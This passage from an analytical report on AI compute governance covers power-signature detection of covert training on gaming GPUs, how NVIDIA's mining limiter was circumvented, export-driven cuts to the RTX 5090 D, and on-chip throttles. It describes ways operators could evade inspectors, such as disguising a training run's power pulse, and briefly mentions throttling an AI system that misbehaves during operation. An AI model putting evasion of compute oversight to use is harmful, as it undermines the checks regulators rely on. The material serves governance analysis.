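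These results come from simulated electricity use. The model of training power uses published measurements, but nobody has checked the model of inference power against a real facility. A large battery between the meter and the cards could also flatten the pulse, and inspectors would then have to move the meter closer to the cards.

The method may work less well on gaming cards because their links are slow. If an exchange takes several seconds, the pulse would be slower than the range searched. Inspectors could extend the range by analyzing longer pieces of the power recording, but some training methods barely produce a pulse. INTELLECT-1's long gaps between exchanges would be visible in an ordinary power log, but so would a render farm's breaks between jobs. Training on a single card is also hard to detect this way, because the pulse on one A100 was only about 0.4% of the power.

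### Lawful loads with the same pulse

A regular pulse in power draw doesn't prove that anyone is training a model. Kimpson and colleagues simulated five other loads with a similar rhythm, including a repeating non-AI calculation, inference requests that arrive at regular intervals, and a card's power controller. Three classifiers labelled each load as training in at least 97% of cases.

Some of these loads are realistic. A real A100's power controller produced a pulse of 0.31 to 0.45 cycles a second whenever the card's load varied. Servers that only read prompts, or that process a large batch of AI tasks overnight, may also pulse. Kimpson and colleagues suggest that inspectors keep a list of known pulses at each site, as astronomers do when they search for gravitational waves. But an operator who knew the list could adjust a training run to match one of its pulses.

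The simulated loads did not include the lawful uses of gaming cards, but most of these uses probably pulse less than training does. Cards rendering separate frames don't pause together, so their fluctuations largely cancel out. The combined fluctuation of 1,000 independent cards is about 32 times that of one card (the square root of 1,000), compared with 1,000 times if the cards are synchronized. Streamed games redraw the picture about 60 times a second, far above the frequency range searched, and players don't act in unison. A scientific simulation spread over many cards is more likely to resemble training, because its cards have to stay synchronized.

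Like the telemetry classifier, the detector might flag a studio's small, lawful training runs, and inspectors can't tell from the pulse how large a run is. Scher and colleagues expect measurements at a site's perimeter to give only "some clues", and would combine them with cameras, on-chip mechanisms and on-site inspectors.

### What to repeat on gaming cards

| Measurement | Tested on | Needed for gaming cards |
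| --- | --- | --- |
| Classifying work by supply current | One H200 | Recordings of renderers, games, miners and simulations |
| Signature check | One H200 running one small AI model | The number of recordings that a farm's changing jobs require |
| Limit on hidden computation (β) | A100s, one at a time | Energy use of rendering and training, and the range of idle power |
| Pulse in a building's power | Simulated data centres | Real measurements of many cards training over slow links |
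| Magnetic sensor for mining | 14 gaming cards, none newer than the RTX 30 series | RTX 40- and 50-series cards, and Pearl |

A card draws some of its power through its slot on the motherboard, and Kimpson's probe didn't measure that power. Nobody has tested one probe on several cards at once, so a farm with 1,000 cards might need 1,000 probes.

A commercial render farm could run the most useful experiment, which would also be one of the cheapest. It would put an electrical probe on a single RTX 5090 for a few weeks of ordinary jobs, then run some training on the same card. The results would show how much the electrical signature varies from film to film, and whether training still stands out.

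## Cards designed to slow particular work

Inspectors would have less to check if gaming cards were bad at training AI. In principle, a maker could sell a card that runs games at full speed but trains AI models slowly. NVIDIA tried a similar limit on cryptocurrency mining in 2021, and miners took a little over a year to defeat it on most cards.

### The Lite Hash Rate cards

In early 2021, Ethereum miners were buying gaming cards in bulk for their fast memory, leaving few in shops for gamers. On 18 February, NVIDIA announced in *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* that its next card, the RTX 3060, would mine Ethereum at about half speed. The card's driver would slow the card when it detected specific features of Ethereum's mining function.

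NVIDIA also launched separate mining cards with no display outputs. Smith and Cutress (2021), in *NVIDIA Nerfs Ethereum Hash Rate & Launches CMP Dedicated Mining Hardware*, found that the fastest was slower and used more power than an ordinary RTX 3080. It made 86 million guesses a second at 320 watts, compared with 98 million at 224 watts for the RTX 3080. Miners couldn't sell the new cards to gamers afterwards.

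In May, NVIDIA extended the limit to newly made RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti cards, as Wuebbling explains in *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers*. Their boxes carried the label "Lite Hash Rate", or LHR. The extension did not cover the RTX 3090, which had more memory and would be more useful for training.

NVIDIA told PC Gamer that a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the card's firmware prevented users from removing the mining limit (*Nvidia says its cryptocurrency mining limiter 'cannot be hacked'*).

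### How the limit fell

NVIDIA itself provided the first way around the limiter in March 2021, when it gave developers and Windows testers a driver, version 470.05, that lacked part of the limiting code. Smith (2021), in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*, explains that NVIDIA could not undo the mistake because the driver had no expiry date and carried NVIDIA's genuine digital signature, so the cards accepted it. NVIDIA withdrew the driver, but people already had copies.

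The driver left some of the protection in place. It was for Windows, while most large mines used Linux, and it still checked how many PCI Express lanes connected the card to the computer. Mines typically used one lane per card, so this check probably slowed many of them. NVIDIA restored the full limit in a later driver, and RTX 3060s shipped from mid-May required that driver, according to Laptop Mag's *Nvidia limits Ethereum mining for RTX 3060 again*.

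Miners then recovered the lost speed in stages. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's LHR Limiter Has Fallen, But Gamers Shouldn't Worry* reports that one mining program reached about 70% of full speed, and another used the spare capacity to mine a second currency. In May 2022, the mining company NiceHash released software that removed the limit from most of the affected cards. In Tom's Hardware's test, an RTX 3080 Ti went from 77 million guesses a second to about 109 million. Two models with a newer version of the limit were still restricted, but Tom's Hardware's *NiceHash Announces 90% LHRv3 Unlock for RTX 3050 and 3080 12GB* soon reported that NiceHash had restored 90% of their speed.

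NVIDIA removed the limit in October 2022, a month after Ethereum stopped paying miners. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Removes Hashrate Limiter for RTX 30-series LHR GPUs* (2022) reported that the new driver's release notes did not mention the change. PC Gamer's *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs* (2022) tested the driver on Ethereum Classic, a smaller currency with a nearly identical mining function. An RTX 3080 Ti sped up from 75 million to 103 million guesses a second.

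Shilov (2022), in *Nvidia Allegedly Restores Mining Performance On GeForce RTX 30 LHR GPUs*, thinks that the trial still made the cards somewhat less attractive to miners. But miners needed only one faulty NVIDIA driver to get around the limit, as Smith and Cutress had warned on the day of the announcement. The limit also did not slow the mining of many other currencies.

A routine software update made every limited card fast again, so the label on the box no longer described the card inside. If an agreement relied on such a limit, inspectors would have to test a sample of cards by training a model on them.

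### Why training is harder to single out

Ethereum mining was easy for NVIDIA to target because every miner had to run the same function, and the network rejected results from any other. Someone training a model, however, can change the number format, batch size or model design and still get a useful result. The disguises that Rahman and Tajdari tested show how much training work can vary.

Mistakes would also do more harm. Suppose a driver slowed the card whenever the classifier detected training, and that its 3.06% false-positive rate held for games, which nobody has tested. A two-hour gaming session contains 240 windows of 30 seconds, so the card would wrongly slow down in about seven of them, and few players would buy such a card.

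A maker can avoid the detection problem by making the card permanently slower at AI arithmetic. NVIDIA has done this for the Chinese market.

### The RTX 5090 D

The RTX 5090 D went on sale in China in January 2025. According to TechNode (2025), it has the same number of cores, clock speeds and 32 GB of memory as the RTX 5090. Its advertised AI speed is 29% lower, at 2,375 trillion operations a second instead of 3,352 trillion.

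The new figure seems to have come from the export rules. Leaving out the doubling from sparse matrices and multiplying by the 4-bit length of the numbers gives the card's total processing performance, the measure in those rules:

2,375 ÷ 2 × 4 = 4,750

That is just below 4,800, where the exemption for gaming chips ends.

Lilly, in *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5090D For China Spotted With Crypto And AI Locks*, found the RTX 5090D's lower AI speed on NVIDIA's product page. NVIDIA did not explain at launch how it had slowed the card, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cuts down the China-specific RTX 5090D AI TOPS performance*. Tom's Hardware's *China-tailored RTX 5090D has AI and cryptomining limiters* relays a rumour from one user of Chiphell, a Chinese hardware forum, that the card locks its performance within three seconds of detecting AI inference or mining and will not work alongside other cards.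 The user also said that generative AI was unaffected, which is hard to reconcile with a lock on inference.

The published cut would do little to stop forbidden training. If it applies equally to 16-bit arithmetic, which NVIDIA's headline figure does not establish, 1,000 of these cards would take about eleven weeks instead of eight to reach 10²⁴ FLOP.

A second version, the RTX 5090 D V2, has 24 GB of memory and 25% less memory bandwidth. Tom's Hardware reports that NVIDIA made these cuts to comply with US export restrictions. Wccftech reports that the V2 is about 2% slower than the first version overall and up to 10% slower in tests with language models.

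A cut meant to slow AI work may have hurt film rendering, a lawful business, more than it hurt AI users. GamerTech Toronto's *NVIDIA RTX 5090 D V2* reports that the card was 10 to 19% slower in Blender and up to about 20% slower in V-Ray, compared with about 10% in language-model tests. This is weak evidence, because GamerTech is a retailer and the AI tests ran finished models instead of training new ones. But it is consistent with what renderers need, since a scene has to fit in the card's memory.

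The V2 was still on the market in mid-2026. After reports that China had banned it, the card maker Colorful said there had been no such decision and that it was still making and selling the card (Mujtaba (2026), in *Colorful Says China Never Actually Banned the RTX 5090 D v2*).

### More distinct cards, and designs that just pass

IAPS recommended that GPU makers look for technical ways to distinguish consumer cards more clearly from data centre cards. Export officials could then write controls that cover data centre cards but not consumer cards. But as IAPS warned, designers can make cards that fall just under a precise technical limit. The RTX 5090 D, for example, is only 50 points below the limit and keeps nearly everything else that makes the RTX 5090 useful.

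Makers have their own reason to limit the AI performance of gaming cards, because a company that can't use them for AI has to buy more expensive ones. IAPS noted that NVIDIA had already done this with some consumer cards. It added that the incentive could reverse, particularly if gaming cards became the only way to sell to Chinese AI companies.

Demand from those companies is now large. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI companies buy 1 million Nvidia GPUs in a single year* (October 2026) cites a Financial Times report that Chinese technology companies bought more than a million NVIDIA gaming and workstation GPUs for AI computing. IAPS had thought a determined effort might take ten years to gather that many gaming cards. The total combines gaming and workstation cards, so it doesn't show how many were slowed versions. Even so, a maker with these customers has little commercial reason to make its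 gaming cards much worse at AI.

### Slowing the path to memory

*Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma, Forzani and colleagues, 2026) proposes building the limit into the chip, where software can't reach it. The proposal addresses a different danger, an AI system that misbehaves while it is running. A trusted authority or a detector on the chip would order the chip to slow down, and the chip would check a cryptographic signature on any order from outside.

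Their method restricts the supply of data to the arithmetic circuits and leaves the circuits themselves unchanged. A GPU's cores get most of their data from two kinds of fast memory on the chip. All the cores share the L2 cache, which reduces how often they need to use the card's slower main memory. Each group of cores also has its own small store, called shared memory, divided into banks that the cores can read at the same time.

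Ma and colleagues tested controls on a simulated A100 accelerator running language models. The table shows how much speed the AI work lost at the strongest setting, which cut a resource to an eighth or made a delay eight times as long. It lists reading a prompt and writing an answer separately because they use the chip differently.

| Control | Speed lost when reading a prompt | Speed lost when writing an answer |
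| --- | --- | --- |
| Smaller L2 cache | 80% | 3% |
| Longer wait for the L2 cache | 3% | 80% |
| Fewer replies from the L2 cache | 66% | 19% |
| Fewer shared-memory banks at a time | 63% | 17% |

The model processes all the tokens of a prompt together, so it uses each of its weights many times. A small cache can't hold the weights long enough, so the chip has to fetch them from main memory repeatedly. A longer wait for each fetch barely matters at this stage, because the chip can work on other tokens in the meantime. The wait matters more when the model writes an answer one token at a time, because the chip then has little else to do.

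Some pairs of controls slow the chip more than their separate effects would suggest. For example, a chip with a smaller cache sends more requests to main memory, so slowing main memory as well reduces its performance more than it would with a larger cache.

The controls would be cheap to build because each needs at most about 10,000 extra one-bit storage cells on a chip with billions of transistors. Ma and colleagues also argue that clever programming would recover little of the lost speed, because the programs they tested already adapt to the hardware.

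The tests did not cover training. Training's forward pass processes many tokens at once, as prompt reading does, so the controls that slow prompt reading would probably slow training too. If they cut the training speed of gaming cards by 80%, 1,000 RTX 5090s would need about 40 weeks instead of eight to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. The cards would still reach 10²² FLOP, the level at which the MIRI draft requires approval, in under three days.

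### What games and other work would lose

Ma and colleagues also ran six ordinary GPU programs from NVIDIA's sample collection, covering science, graphics and format conversion. They plot the results without giving percentages, but the curves show that the memory controls slowed these programs far less than they slowed the AI work. The exception was a simulation on a three-dimensional grid, which relies on shared memory and slowed when the chip restricted it. Switching off some of the cores, the simplest alternative, slowed almost everything.

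None of the six programs was a modern game or a film renderer. This is a serious gap, because DLSS, which enlarges images and generates extra frames in games, uses the same matrix circuits as AI training. NVIDIA promoted DLSS as a selling point in the post that announced its limit on cryptocurrency mining. A maker can't remove the circuits without removing features that gamers pay for.

A mild slowdown might go unnoticed. Tom's Hardware doubted that the RTX 5090 D's lower AI speed would matter much for frame generation. An 80% cut in AI speed would be harder to miss. A game running at 60 frames a second has 16.7 milliseconds for each frame. If its neural networks normally took 2 milliseconds (an assumption, since the time varies by game and card), they would take 10 after the cut, leaving 6.7 milliseconds for the rest of the work instead of 14.7.

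Nobody has measured whether the memory controls would slow DLSS that much. DLSS's networks process a whole image at once, which may make their work more like a language model processing a prompt than generating an answer. Effects studios would have similar concerns about the AI denoisers in their renderers.

Makers could instead restrict features that games don't need, such as fast data transfer between cards. Recent gaming cards already lack this feature, yet Schultheis and Alistarh trained models on them efficiently by sending data through the host computer. A complete ban on using several cards in one machine, like the one the Chiphell user described, would be harder to work around, but it would also affect honest render farms, which commonly put two or more cards in each machine.

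### New sales and old cards

The most promising design is probably a throttle inside the chip that stays off during normal use. Inspectors could hold the key. A render farm between films could let inspectors throttle its cards, which would be less drastic than sealing them, and a gaming service could do the same with its spare cards each night. For this to work, inspectors would need to be sure the owner couldn't turn the throttle off and nobody else could turn it on.

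Permanently slower cards would also make small holdings less worrying. If cards ran at a fifth of the RTX 5090's 16-bit speed, it would take 378 of them to exceed the MIRI draft's limit of 16 H100-equivalents, instead of 76. RENDER4YOU's 250 cards would fall below the limit, as would the average Shunwang machine room if it used one such card per channel. A studio's choice of card would give inspectors a clue they don't get today. If slow cards rendered films just as well, a studio that paid extra for fast ones would have to explain why.

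These limits can apply only to cards that makers have not yet sold. In 2021, NVIDIA told PC Gamer that existing cards would keep their full mining speed (*Nvidia is 'not limiting the performance of GPUs already sold'*). It had little choice because, as Smith and Cutress pointed out, owners could have kept their old drivers. A throttle inside the chip is even less useful for cards already sold, because nobody can add new circuits to a finished card.

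New designs would also take years to spread. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that governance mechanisms on AI chips would take 18 months to four years to develop, then another four years to become sufficiently widespread. If gaming cards took as long and work began in January 2027, slowed cards would become common between mid-2032 and the start of 2035. Meanwhile, training methods would keep improving, and at the threefold yearly rate that Scher and colleagues cite, they would offset a fivefold slowdown in about a year and a half.

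Cards also stay useful for years. The RTX 3090 dates from 2020, and the laboratory in Taiwan was still running six of them in April 2026. The RTX 5090s that companies are buying now could still be training models at full speed in the early 2030s.
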